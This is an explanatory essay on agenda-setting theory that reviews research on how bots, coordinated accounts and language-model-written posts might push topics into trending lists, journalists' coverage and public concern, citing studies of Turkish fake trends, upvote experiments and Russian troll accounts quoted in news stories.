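# How machine-generated discourse could set the agenda for human news and attention

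## What setting an agenda means, and who the machine speakers are

Agenda-setting is the transfer of salience, or prominence, from media coverage to the public. Topics that newspapers and broadcasters cover heavily tend to become the topics their audiences call important. Researchers first tested the idea in 1968, when people wrote nearly all the coverage. Software now produces part of what the public reads. Automated accounts repost messages, language models write posts and articles, and chatbots answer questions about the news. The question is whether this text can also lead journalists to cover a topic more and voters to worry about it more.

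Suppose several hundred automated accounts begin reposting complaints about waiting times at a city's hospital. The complaints reach a platform's trending topics, where a reporter at the local paper notices them and writes a story. Two other outlets then cover it. A voter who had been worrying mainly about rent reads the stories, and when a pollster calls the next week, she names the hospital as the city's biggest problem. The coverage has changed which problem she ranks first, though she may have no new opinion about who should fix it.

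### The Chapel Hill study

An agenda, in this research, is a set of topics ranked by how much attention each gets. McCombs points out in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that the word is purely descriptive and doesn't imply a hidden aim. A newspaper's agenda is the pattern left by countless daily decisions about what to print. The public's agenda is short. Usually only five or six issues are each named as the most important problem by at least a tenth of poll respondents, according to Ardèvol-Abreu, Gil de Zúñiga and McCombs (2020) in *Orígenes y desarrollo de la teoría de la agenda setting en Comunicación*. A topic that rises is therefore likely to push another one down.

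Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, professors at the University of North Carolina, measured both agendas during the 1968 presidential campaign and published the result in 1972. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill who had not yet committed to a candidate. Their question, quoted in Weiss (2009), *Agenda-Setting Theory*, asked what concerned people most "regardless of what politicians say", and which two or three things the government should concentrate on. They ranked the five main issues by the percentage of voters who named each one, and foreign policy came first, followed by law and order.

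McCombs and Shaw analysed nine news sources that these voters used: four local newspapers, *The New York Times*, the magazines *Time* and *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They ranked the same issues by how much coverage each received in these sources. McCombs and Valenzuela (2007), in *The Agenda-Setting Theory*, call the match between the voters' ranking and the media's nearly perfect. Five issues can be ranked in 120 different orders, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the match.

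McCombs and Shaw were also surprised to find that voters' concerns matched the news as a whole more closely than coverage of the party or candidate they leaned towards, as Ardèvol-Abreu and colleagues recount. The prevailing theory had predicted the opposite, because it held that people notice mainly the messages that suit them.

None of this settled which way the influence ran. Coverage may have shaped what voters cared about. Editors may equally have printed what readers already cared about, and Weiss notes that some scholars see outlets as responding to ratings and market research this way. Events may also have driven both lists, as the Vietnam War could easily have done for foreign policy in 1968. A single comparison, in one town over a few weeks, cannot separate these explanations. Because it compared totals, it also could not show that any particular voter who read more about law and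 order came to rank it higher. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) reported that researchers still disagreed about the direction of influence after a decade and many imitations.

McCombs and Valenzuela concede that Chapel Hill gave "only limited evidence of causality". Researchers then ran panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, in Charlotte in 1972 and in three other communities in 1976. The results supported the view that the media influence the public. Chapel Hill's near-perfect match was not typical, however. A later meta-analysis, cited in *An Expanded Perspective on Agenda-Setting Effects* (Guo, Vu and McCombs, 2012), put the average correlation between media and public agendas at +0.53, where zero means no relation and +1 a perfect match. That is substantial, but it leaves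 much room for personal experience, conversation and events to shape the public agenda too.

The ambiguity of 1968 also arises with automated accounts. If bots and newspapers emphasise the same topics in the same month, the bots may have led the newspapers or copied them, or both may have reacted to the same event.

### Topics, attributes and networks

Researchers now distinguish three levels of agenda-setting. The first concerns which topics stand out, as in Chapel Hill. The second, attribute agenda-setting, concerns which aspects or tone of a topic stand out. In Japan's 1993 general election, news coverage of political reform focused more on the political system than on politicians' ethics, and a survey found the same emphasis among the public. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, count this as evidence for the second level.

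At the third level, the media pass on to the public a network of links between topics or attributes. If news stories keep mentioning the Iraq War and the September 11 attacks together, readers come to associate the two. Guo and McCombs tested this using the 2002 races for governor and senator in Texas. They took ten traits of candidates, such as leadership and experience, and counted how often each pair appeared in the same article in the *Austin American-Statesman*. They then counted the pairs in the answers of 417 adults who had said what they would tell a friend about each candidate. Experience had the most links in both sets of counts, but among the named traits, the newspaper most often paired it with credibility, while respondents most often paired it with competence.

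An automated account that adds the same hashtag to every story about a politician could influence the agenda at these two levels even if the amount of coverage stayed the same.

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with agenda-setting, and the hospital example helps to separate them.

Agenda-setting changes how high the hospital ranks among the voter's concerns, whereas persuasion would change her opinion on whether the city should spend more on it. The political scientist Bernard Cohen made this distinction in 1963, when he wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Weiss points to hundreds of later studies in which coverage also affected opinions, so the distinction is now less clear.

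Framing is how a story presents an issue. A story can treat the long waits as a failure of management or as a shortage of nurses, and each version emphasizes a different cause and remedy. McCombs regards framing as a selection of attributes, which would make it nearly the same as second-level agenda setting. Others object, with some reason, that a frame such as "guns deter crime" is an argument, not an attribute of gun control. Weaver and colleagues say the answer depends on how one defines a frame.

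Priming comes afterwards, because once the hospital is on her mind, the voter may start to judge the mayor by it. Iyengar and colleagues define priming as a change in the standards people use to evaluate government. Both effects occurred in the United States during the Persian Gulf War of 1991. Heavy television coverage put the war at the top of the public's list of problems, and the first President Bush's popularity came to depend on foreign policy rather than the economy.

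Agenda-building covers efforts by governments, firms and campaigns to shape what the media report, traditionally through press releases, news conferences and planned events. Someone who uses bots to get the hospital into the paper is doing agenda-building by cheaper means, whether or not the public then cares more about hospitals.

### The machine speakers

Public text and engagement from software come from at least five kinds of source, and the evidence about them is very uneven.

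Repost bots are the oldest and best-studied machine speakers. They are a type of social bot, which *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) defines as an account partly or fully controlled by software. They mainly repost, like and repeat what others have written. *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) found that people wrote far more new content and that bots relied more on retweeting. *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media*, a review of COVID-19 research, describes the same pattern and also reports shorter gaps between a bot's posts. Much of what these accounts shared was journalism. Pew Research Center (2018) found that the 500 most active suspected bots posted 22 percent of tweeted links to popular news sites, while the 500 most active humans posted about 6 percent. In those cases a news outlet published the story before a bot shared it, the reverse of the order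 in the hospital example.

Other accounts, which first appeared well before ChatGPT, use a language model to write their own posts. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) traces a burst of activity in late 2020 and early 2021 to accounts that used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to imitate the users of particular Reddit communities. Those bots mostly talked in forums set aside for bots. Current models can write fluent replies anywhere, and a person may review all, some or none of their posts.

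AI agents, systems that choose and take actions with little human direction, also have platforms of their own. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) examines Social.AI, an app in which each human user posts to a crowd of AI followers. On Chirper, agents write every post and comment, and people can only watch. The best-known case is Moltbook, whose agents became a news story. Talk on such a site reaches the wider public only if somebody shares it elsewhere, for example in a screenshot or a news report.

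Automated news sites publish articles that a language model has written or rewritten, often with the name and layout of an ordinary newspaper. AI answer services, such as chatbots and the summaries above search results, reply to one person at a time, so their text doesn't need to trend or attract reposts before someone reads it.

These kinds overlap, and none is inherently deceptive. Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, has posted more than 600 million comments under its own name, and many of the 3,389 bots that Sun and colleagues sorted into 18 types openly do useful work. An inauthentic account is one that misrepresents who runs it, and a paid person can run ten of them under false names without any software.

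Most older research examined social bots on Twitter, mainly accounts that reposted content. *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026) describes recent bot detectors that were still trained largely on public datasets of Twitter accounts, and most of those datasets have dates from 2017 to 2019 in their names. Findings about whether bots of that era swayed the news apply to amplification through reposting. They may not apply well to accounts that can hold a conversation, and they barely apply to answer services.

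### How many accounts are automated

Published estimates run from under 5 percent to nearly half, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest figure comes from Twitter itself. In disclosures cited in *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), the company put false or spam accounts below 5 percent of its "monetizable daily active users", its reported measure of active users. This was not a count of bots, since an openly automated weather account, for example, is neither false nor spam. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) estimated that bots made up 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts. That estimate used a classifier trained on accounts already labelled as bot or human, so "bot" here means an account that behaves like those labelled as bots. Both figures predate Twitter's renaming to X and the arrival of cheap language models.

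Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, attribute 20 percent of social media chatter about world events to bots. Yu and colleagues paraphrase their broad category as including bots that create, distribute and curate content and that start or end online relationships, whatever the purpose. Ng later found that bots made up about 20 percent, on average, of the accounts affiliated with each country in a large dataset, and 29.9 percent of a set of Telegram users.

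Such numbers usually depend on a cutoff. A detector gives each account a probability of being a bot, and the researcher chooses how high that probability must be for the account to count as one. One of Ng's tools uses 0.7. A lower cutoff yields more bots from the same data, regardless of any errors the detector makes. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* classed 44,121 of 93,499 sampled Twitter accounts as bots, with a cutoff of 0.65 for one of its two detection methods. The paper warns that any fixed cutoff is a simplification, and it repeats its analyses at others.

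Bots' share of posts also differs from their share of accounts, because bots can post more than people. In one labelled dataset, bots made up 43 percent of accounts but produced 52 percent of posts. The 43 percent applies to that dataset, not to the platform as a whole.

On Reddit, the number of active known bots has fallen since early 2022, according to Sun and colleagues. They counted only accounts that users had recognised as bots and rated at least ten times, and most of these bots were helpful. They say they are probably undercounting covert bots, which tend to disappear before they collect enough ratings.

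A reasonable working estimate is that machine accounts produce about a fifth of the talk about major events, though the share varies widely between topics. This measures only their presence. An account that posts all day but has no readers doesn't change which issues people consider important.

### The path from a post to public concern

For machine-generated discourse to set the public's agenda in the way the hospital example imagines, four things have to happen:

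1. Visibility: automated activity makes a topic look popular, either to people or to the algorithms that rank posts.
2. Journalists' uptake: a reporter notices the topic and covers it when the paper would otherwise have left it alone.
3. Copying between outlets: other newsrooms, or automated news sites, take up the story. Researchers call this intermedia agenda-setting.
4. Public concern: the coverage changes which problems people consider important.

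The last of these links has the most evidence, with hundreds of studies, nearly all of them about coverage by human journalists. A topic that succeeds at one link may still fail at the next. If topics had a 50% chance at each of the four links, independently of the others, one in sixteen would succeed at all four. The real chances are surely not 50%, and one story in a widely read paper may make up for a weak start.

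AI answer services reach people more directly. Someone who asks a chatbot what is going on in the world gets a selection of topics with no trending list, and perhaps no front page, in between. Showing that this sets the agenda requires evidence about which topics the service selects and whether readers take that selection as a guide to what matters.

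## How automated activity makes a topic look popular

Nobody can read everything on a large platform, so the platform shows each user a small selection. That selection depends heavily on how many accounts have posted about a topic, replied to a post or voted for it. Software can post, reply and vote, so a few hundred automated accounts can make complaints about a hospital look like widespread public concern, both to readers and in the counts the platform uses to select posts.

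Twitter's trending list, launched in 2010, shows phrases and hashtags that are unusually active in a country or region. Everyone in the same place, including reporters looking for stories, sees much the same list. Twitter never published its exact method, but *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) quotes the company as saying that it considered the number of posts, the diversity of the people posting and "organic volume increases above the norm". A topic can therefore trend without drawing many posts, as long as it draws more than usual.

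Ranked feeds sort individual posts. Reddit's r/popular feed shows everyone the same list and favours posts that are currently drawing votes and comments. The For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) differs from user to user. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the feed gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, predicts how the user would engage with each one, filters out unsuitable posts and mixes the rest with advertisements.

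The public counts under a post can also affect readers directly. A complaint with 400 likes looks common, whether the likes came from people or bots.

### A simple burst score

A burst score measures how unusual the current activity on a topic is:

z = (posts now − usual posts) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical size of the topic's ups and downs. A score of 0 means an average hour. A score of 3 means activity is three standard deviations above average, which seldom happens by chance.

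Suppose 200 automated posts appear within an hour, first about the hospital and then about a national election. All the numbers here are invented.

| Topic | Usual posts per hour | Standard deviation | Posts now | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 20 | 10 | 220 | 20 |
| National election | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,200 | 0.1 |

The hospital scores (220 − 20) / 10 = 20, which is an enormous burst. The election scores (20,200 − 20,000) / 2,000 = 0.1, which looks like any other hour. If topics needed a score above 3 to make the list, the hospital would need just over 30 extra posts and the election just over 6,000.

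The score also fades if the activity continues. Once the accounts have posted 200 times an hour for several months, the usual level becomes 220 and the score returns to 0. A trending list is therefore a poor guide to what people care about most. Thousands of people may complain about rent every day without the topic trending, because the number of complaints stays the same.

On real lists, topics also compete for a limited number of places, and platforms try to discount spam. Twitter also looked at the diversity of people posting, so 200 posts from one account should have counted for less than one post each from 200 accounts.

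### Fake trends in Turkey

The best evidence that automated accounts can put topics on Twitter's trending list comes from Turkey. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) uncovered a trade there in fake trends, created by astroturfing, or faking a grassroots campaign. Many accounts posted the same phrase at almost the same moment and deleted their posts within minutes. Twitter didn't check whether the posts still existed, so the phrase often trended after they were gone. Some of the accounts were fake, and others belonged to real people who had partly lost control of them.

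The deletions hid the activity from users but also gave it a recognisable pattern. The researchers suspected that a scheme offering free followers was hijacking accounts, so they enrolled an account of their own as bait. Over six months the hijackers used it to post 563 tweets, which they quickly deleted. The tweets contained phrases that were about to trend, along with strings of unrelated dictionary words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".

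Elmas and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in an archive that held 1 percent of all tweets and recorded deletions. They labelled several thousand Turkish trends by hand and used them to build a simple classifier. It flagged a trend as fake if accounts had deleted at least four of the archived nonsense tweets about it, and more than 45 percent of them. Four deleted tweets in the archive imply about 400 on the whole platform. In testing, every trend the classifier flagged was fake, and it missed about 1 percent of the fakes.

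The classifier found 32,895 fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, promoted by more than 108,000 accounts. Fakes made up 6.6 percent of the trends in Turkey's top 50 over that period, which the researchers consider an underestimate. The share was much larger near the top of the list. In the summer of 2019, when the researchers recorded the list every five minutes, fakes made up 26.7 percent of the trends that reached Turkey's top ten on an average day and 47.5 percent of those that reached its top five. Fakes also made up 19.7 percent of the trends in the worldwide top ten.

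That summer may not have been typical, because Istanbul was rerunning its mayoral election. The top-five share peaked at 68.4 percent four days before the vote. Elmas and colleagues looked for the same pattern in trends outside Turkey and found no case they could confirm, so we can't use the Turkish percentages to estimate how common fake trends were in other countries.

Most of these phrases had no earlier following. In at least 90.6 percent of the cases that the researchers could time, the accounts created the trend from scratch. They seemed to be lifting one already on the list in only 3.7 percent. This fits how the burst score works, since almost any activity counts as a burst for a phrase that nobody has used before. Of the hashtag attacks that the classifier could detect, 94.8 percent reached the list. The true success rate is probably lower, because an attack with too few accounts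 would both fail and escape detection.

Elmas and colleagues sorted 6,566 fake trends from 2019 and found that about a third were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites. Political slogans made up 12 percent, and another 19 percent were appeals to the government, including one demanding jobs for 5,000 food engineers. The same groups of accounts promoted slogans for rival parties, which suggests that their operators were selling a service rather than promoting a cause of their own.

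Phrases that reached the list drew very different responses. An advertisement for a café attracted only the automated accounts. A slogan telling Syrians to get out, which the accounts pushed onto the list in September 2018, set off a public controversy, and much of the reaction was hostile to it. Several academic papers later treated the hashtag as a spontaneous product of public feeling, and one traced it to fear of a new wave of migration.

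### What a place on the list adds

A trending list's effect on attention is hard to measure because the event that puts a topic on the list usually keeps people talking anyway. Fans would tweet about the Super Bowl with or without a list. Schlessinger and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only manufactured trends, where no outside event could explain the extra posts. They used 418 hashtags from the Turkish attacks and 75 from India's 2019 general election. In India, volunteers for the governing party, the BJP, had agreed in WhatsApp groups to post prepared messages at a set time. These volunteers were people, not bots, but the study examined the list's effect on a hashtag after it began trending.

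The researchers first removed the campaigns' own tweets. They separated the remaining users by whether they followed someone who had already used the hashtag. Those who did might have picked it up from that person, while the others had probably found it on the trending list. Finally, the researchers estimated how much tweeting jumped when a hashtag entered the list, allowing for changes over time and differences between hashtags.

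Trending raised the number of new tweets with these hashtags by 60 to 130 percent. Few people had been using them, so the increase came to about one extra tweet a minute, and it faded quickly. Moving from the top 50 into the top ten added about 4 percent more, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

People who apparently found a hashtag on the list were less active and had fewer followers than those who got it from someone they followed. In the Indian data, though, they exposed about 40 percent of their followers to it, compared with 20 percent for the other group. A campaign that wants to reach people beyond its own supporters may benefit more from this exposure than from the extra tweets.

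Schlessinger and colleagues conclude that the trending page may not be a very powerful tool for setting agendas. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the page doesn't make many people post. They couldn't count users who saw a hashtag, took it as a sign of what others were worried about and wrote nothing. The voter in the hospital example never posts either. Their method also tends to understate the effect, because it attributes a post to the follower network whenever the person posting followed anyone who had already used the hashtag, and some of the BJP's accounts had millions of followers. Even so, they expect the true effect on posting to be modest.

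### One early vote

The effect of a visible count is easier to isolate, because researchers can add votes at random. They need to do this because highly rated comments may simply be good comments, as Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor describe such an experiment on an unnamed news-discussion site. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments one upvote, one downvote or neither.

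The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, according to MIT News, and such comments ended with ratings 25 percent higher on average. Downvotes had no lasting effect overall, because other users corrected them. Upvotes had this effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in general news or economics. The site ordered comments by time, so a better position on the page can't explain the extra votes, and people seem to have responded to the rating itself.

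On Reddit, votes also determine where a post appears. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, had a program give each of 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote. One upvote raised the final score by 11.02 percent on average, not counting the added vote. Upvoted posts averaged just over 32 points, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, so the gain was only about three points.

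The effect varied greatly around that average. Most posts finished with two points or fewer whatever the program did, and the upvote mattered most among high-scoring posts. Upvoted posts were 24.6 percent more likely than untouched ones to reach 2,000 points, a level at which many Reddit users would see them. Glenski and Weninger attribute the effect mainly to visibility, because an upvote moves a post up, more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes.

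For comments, by contrast, an added upvote did not significantly raise the average score, while an added downvote cut it by 37.4 percent. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, and the researchers suspect that in long threads one downvote was enough to hide a new comment. Automated votes could therefore hide material as well as promote it.

More recent data show the same kind of loop with comments instead of votes. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They compared posts that were similar in age, rank and earlier activity. Receiving more than 11 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up by about 11 percent and lowered its odds of moving down by about 12 percent. Moving up at least one place then increased the rate of new comments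 by 8 percent. The comparisons were matched rather than randomized, so hidden differences between the posts may remain. The study also didn't separate human comments from automated ones, so it is unclear whether Reddit's ranking discounts the automated ones.

The experimenters cast single votes on posts they had not picked for their content. An organised group would instead cast many votes on one post, which might have a much larger effect or might set off the platform's defences.

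Observations of real campaigns suggest that coordinated accounts have a modest advantage in spreading messages. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, examined retweets from the month before the 2019 British general election. They classed accounts as coordinated if their retweeting histories were exceptionally similar. These accounts retweeted sooner than others and drew in slightly more users, but adding more of them brought no further gain once they made up about half of the accounts spreading a message. Coordinated accounts aren't necessarily bots, since fans and activists also coordinate. The accounts may also have been good at choosing messages that would have spread anyway.

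### Bots that few people repost

The case against bots having much influence rests on measuring how much other users retweet them. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) examines Twitter activity during the 2017 Catalan independence referendum and France's 2018 Yellow Vest protests. A detector classed about four in ten accounts as unverified bots. These bots retweeted others more than chance would predict, but other users retweeted them far less than they retweeted verified media accounts, which made up less than 1 percent of accounts. After allowing for followers and activity, bots were only slightly more central than ordinary people.

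The "media" accounts in this comparison were news organisations, journalists and public figures whose identity Twitter had verified but whose posting the detector classified as bot-like. The finding therefore shows that people retweet known sources far more than unknown ones, not that they ignore automated posts.

This is compatible with the Turkish results, because a retweet counts toward the account that wrote the message. If 200 bots repost a patient's complaint about the hospital, the patient's account becomes prominent and the bots' accounts don't. The Turkish accounts are an extreme case, since most of them deleted their posts before the phrase had trended. Hardly anyone could have retweeted them, yet the phrases they pushed made up almost half of the top five trends.

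The size of the topic matters too. The Yellow Vests and the Catalan referendum were huge stories that newsrooms were covering hourly. They resemble the election in the table, where extra posts are a small share of the normal traffic. The Turkish operators mostly used phrases that had no existing traffic.

González-Bailón and De Domenico tested whether bot retweets explained why some news outlets were more prominent on Twitter than their web audience would suggest. Outlets with more bot retweets tended to be more prominent, but they also had more human retweets, and the proportion that came from bots made no difference. This is decent evidence that bots didn't determine which outlets people saw during those two events. The researchers did not examine hashtag hijacking or the manipulation of rankings, where they think bots may be more effective.

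### What current systems count and remove

Verification has changed since those studies. In 2017 and 2018 Twitter gave its blue badge to accounts it considered of public interest, which helped to distinguish a newspaper from a bot. X now sells a checkmark by subscription. *In Bad Faith* (2026) examined replies to popular posts by mainstream media and government accounts on X. Replies from verified accounts appeared higher, at an average position of 32.8, compared with 59.8 for unverified ones. The ranking system may boost replies with a checkmark, or paying users may reply faster or attract more likes.

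Bekavac and Mayer traced X's For You feed backwards from the screen through about 615,000 lines of published code. They found that the system attaches information to each post about whether the poster is verified, but the release omits the weights used in production. They also counted 13 points where the working code relies on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and the problem grew in 2025 when X gave its language model, Grok, a role in moderation and ranking. Outsiders can see that a Grok spam filter exists, but they can't tell how much automated engagement gets past it.

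The code shows that For You, unlike a trending list, ranks posts by how a particular user will probably respond. Automated likes therefore help a post only if they change that prediction or get the post into the pool of candidates. Some responses also count for more than others. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis of the 2023 release by Messing, who reported that a reply carried 27 times the weight of a like. X may have changed the figure since. If replies still count for much more, accounts that use language models to start conversations could affect the feed more than the repost bots studied in most older research.

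Platforms do remove automated accounts, but often late. By July 2020 Twitter had suspended 27,731, or roughly a quarter, of the accounts that Elmas and colleagues had linked to fake trends. Another fifth had disappeared without being suspended, perhaps because their owners deleted them. The researchers reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. Late suspensions matter because operators reuse their accounts. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes the same accounts taking part in one attack after another. Twitter could have made this technique less effective without identifying any bots, by excluding deleted posts when it calculated trends.

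Newer campaigns may not need a trending list. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts that published identical videos promoting one political candidate within five minutes of each other. A later check found twice as many such accounts as in August. The accounts used no hashtags, possibly to avoid moderation, so anyone watching only for suspicious hashtags would have missed them.

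## How journalists turn online activity into news

A topic that bots have pushed onto a trending list becomes news only if a reporter decides to cover it. In the hospital example, the reporter at the local paper might use the complaints as a tip that something is wrong, as a sign that readers care about it, or as a source of quotations.

A news tip can come from a single post. For example, a reporter might see a complaint about a hospital and call to ask how long patients are waiting. Automated accounts can write that post, or repeat a real patient's post until the reporter sees it. If the waits are long, the story is true and the paper has nothing to correct. The bots have still influenced the news agenda, because the reporter might otherwise have spent the day reporting on rents.

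The number of complaints can also affect what a newspaper covers. Journalists often treat likes and retweets as signs of what the public feels or wants to read, according to research reviewed in *Algorithmic Agents in the Hybrid Media System* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2022). In one study it cites, outlets gave more attention to the storylines their readers viewed most, although editors insist that they guard against this. Repost bots are well suited to influencing coverage this way because they raise retweet counts.

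Journalists can distrust online evidence of public opinion and still be influenced by it. *From the Streets to the Tweets* (Beckers and Strikovic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 143 Flemish political journalists saw different kinds of evidence about public opinion. They considered opinion polls more representative than Twitter, but a selection of citizens' tweets most strongly influenced their own estimates of what the public thought, especially on soft news. A few vivid posts may therefore influence journalists more than a large count does.

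Posts are also convenient to quote. Reporters once had to find ordinary people's views in the street or by telephone, but they can embed a post in seconds. Duan and colleagues cite work that describes tweets as "interchangeable building blocks" in a story, which journalists often don't verify as they would other sources. A bot that only reposts can make other people's words easier to find, while an account that uses a language model can write the words that journalists quote.

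### Tweets against news-agency headlines

Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux, who study journalism, tested whether reporters take anonymous tweets seriously as news. In an online experiment published in 2020, they asked 212 working journalists in the United States to judge how newsworthy headlines were. Some headlines appeared as anonymous tweets and others as Associated Press items.

Journalists who frequently used Twitter in their own work rated the tweets as no less newsworthy than the agency's headlines, while those who used it less rated them lower. Duan and colleagues cite the frequent users' ratings as evidence that tweets can influence what editors decide to cover.

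The Associated Press is a demanding comparison, because newsrooms pay for its reports and often print them with little further checking. Like posts from a new automated account, the anonymous tweets had no reputation behind them. But the journalists had chosen how much to use Twitter, so the experiment can't show that using it changed their judgement. Frequent users may already have trusted it more. Rating a headline in a survey is also easier than defending it to an editor, so the result is better evidence of which tweets reporters would pursue than of which they would publish.

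### Russian accounts in news stories

*The Twitter Exploit* (Lukito, Wells and colleagues, 2018) searched 33 news outlets for stories published between January 2015 and September 2017 that mentioned accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that posed online as American citizens and activists. The search covered the 100 accounts that other users had retweeted most in October 2016, out of 2,752 that Twitter had linked to the agency.

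Leaving out duplicates and stories about the Russian campaign itself, they found 116 articles in 32 of the 33 outlets, including *The Washington Post*, NPR and *USA Today*. Only Vice had none. That is only about three and a half articles a month across all 33 outlets, and half of the 32 published just one. The outlets also included several British papers and Russia Today, a Russian state broadcaster, which published seven of the articles. But the search could find only stories that named or embedded an account, so it would have missed any story whose reporter got the idea from a tweet and didn't quote it.

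Most of the articles treated the accounts as ordinary people or political activists, and usually embedded their tweets without comment. About two-thirds used the accounts as sources of opinion. In August 2016, for example, NPR quoted an account called Jenn Abrams as one of two examples of anger at Senator Bernie Sanders for buying a beachfront house. A HuffPost story about reactions to an Iranian director's Oscar speech contained 17 tweets, including ten in a row with no remarks from the writer, and one of those ten came from the agency.

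Lukito and colleagues identified false information in only seven of the articles. Most of the rest would have passed a fact-check. The person supposed to hold an opinion about Sanders's house was fake, but the opinion itself was neither true nor false.

It's less clear that the accounts changed which topics the outlets covered. About two-thirds of the articles reported on something that had happened on Twitter, such as a hashtag or a backlash, and the agency's tweet was often one among many. The most common story, with six articles, was about the winner of Miss USA 2017 and her remarks on health care. Newspapers would have covered the pageant anyway, but the tweets may have helped make the argument over her remarks a larger part of the story, which would be attribute agenda-setting.

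In 14 of the articles, about 12 percent, the agency's tweet was the only source of the news. These articles are the least likely to have run without the tweet. In one, the Daily Caller reported that the Islamic State had published a colouring book for children. The researchers couldn't establish whether the book existed. Other outlets, some apparently without asking CNN first, repeated a false claim shared by the Jenn Abrams account that CNN had accidentally shown half an hour of pornography in the Boston area.

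The accounts got coverage even from journalists who disagreed with them. Liberal outlets published nearly half of the articles, yet conservative-sounding tweets appeared in 62 percent of the articles and liberal ones in 14 percent. Liberal outlets often quoted the conservative tweets to criticise them. An operator who only wants a subject in the news can therefore provoke opponents into covering it.

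People ran these accounts, so the study by Lukito and colleagues isn't evidence that bots got into the news. Twitter seems to have considered the accounts it linked to the agency mainly human-controlled, and it distinguished them from 50,258 other Russian-linked accounts that it classed as automated. Lukito and colleagues took no position on how much automation the agency used.

Reporters sometimes did little to check false identities such as Jenn Abrams. If they didn't find out whether she existed, they also wouldn't have found out whether a person or a program wrote her tweets. A current language model could write a short, sharp opinion about a senator's house, and the same reporters would probably have quoted it.

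Writing good lines may not be enough to get an account into the news, however. Only 19 of the 100 accounts appeared in any article, and five of them supplied 78 percent of the references. The researchers also searched for 20 randomly chosen agency accounts from outside the top 100 and found none in the news. An operator using software would probably still need a few accounts with a real following. Automated retweets might help build that following, though this study didn't test that.

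### Trump's tweets and cable news

The agency's accounts had to get noticed before anyone would quote them, but newsrooms were already watching Donald Trump's account. Marques Pereira's *Trumping the News* compared the 20,568 tweets Trump posted from 2015 to 2020, excluding retweets and very short messages, with timestamped transcripts from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC.

The study measured coverage in 15-minute steps before and after each tweet. It counted the three-word phrases shared by the tweet and the broadcasts, and estimated how long the channels spent on the tweet's subject. The channels were not giving the subject unusual attention before Trump posted, which suggests that he was not usually reacting to television. All three increased their coverage of it within minutes of the tweet. Over the next two and a quarter hours, a tweet added an average of 1 minute 13 seconds of coverage, a fourfold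 increase.

Marques Pereira checked whether the tweets were following the channels' own coverage, and whether breaking stories had prompted both the tweets and the coverage. After tweets that closely resembled what the channels had just broadcast, the channels moved away from the subject, and the increase came entirely from the remaining tweets. Tweets that had little in common with the surrounding online news still raised coverage, though by less than tweets about current stories.

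This is much stronger evidence of causation than a match between two agendas over a month. The effect of a single tweet was still small. A fourfold increase of that size implies that the channels had been spending only about 20 seconds on the subject before the tweet, and the extra time was less than 1 percent of the period measured. An anchor reading the tweet aloud would also count as coverage. Trump could reliably get a subject onto the air, and the extra seconds accumulated over up to 5,000 tweets a year.

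The channels began following Trump's tweets in this way in 2016. The effect was largest in 2017, his first year as president, and then declined. Marques Pereira suggests that the channels gradually learned which tweets interested their viewers. Trump had tweeted throughout 2015, so the later start fits the idea that his political importance mattered more than what he tweeted. The study also found that CNN's viewers approved of Trump less in the hours after the channel showed one of his tweets in 2020, but this is a change of opinion rather than evidence of agenda-setting.

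An automated account with an unknown name has none of this standing, but it can gain some if a prominent person repeats its message. Lukito and colleagues cite earlier research showing that partisan politicians and commentators, especially on the right, often retweeted the Russian agency's accounts. When a politician repeats a message this way, the newsroom sees the politician's post, and it can't learn where the message began by checking that the politician is real.

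### Where journalists look for stories now

All this evidence comes from Twitter before 2021, and journalists have since changed their habits. An earlier Pew Research Center survey found that 94 percent of American journalists used social media for work, most often Twitter and Facebook. The newest large survey is Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report*. In January and February 2026, Cision asked 1,899 journalists and other media professionals in 19 countries and territories where they most often found story ideas, and respondents could choose several answers.

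| Source of story ideas | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Press releases, pitches and media kits | 66% |
| Social media | 45% |
| Other media outlets | 37% |
| Networking and industry events | 35% |
| News agencies | 32% |
| Newsletters or industry events | 20% |
| Tip lines or anonymous submissions | 17% |
| AI tools | 10% |

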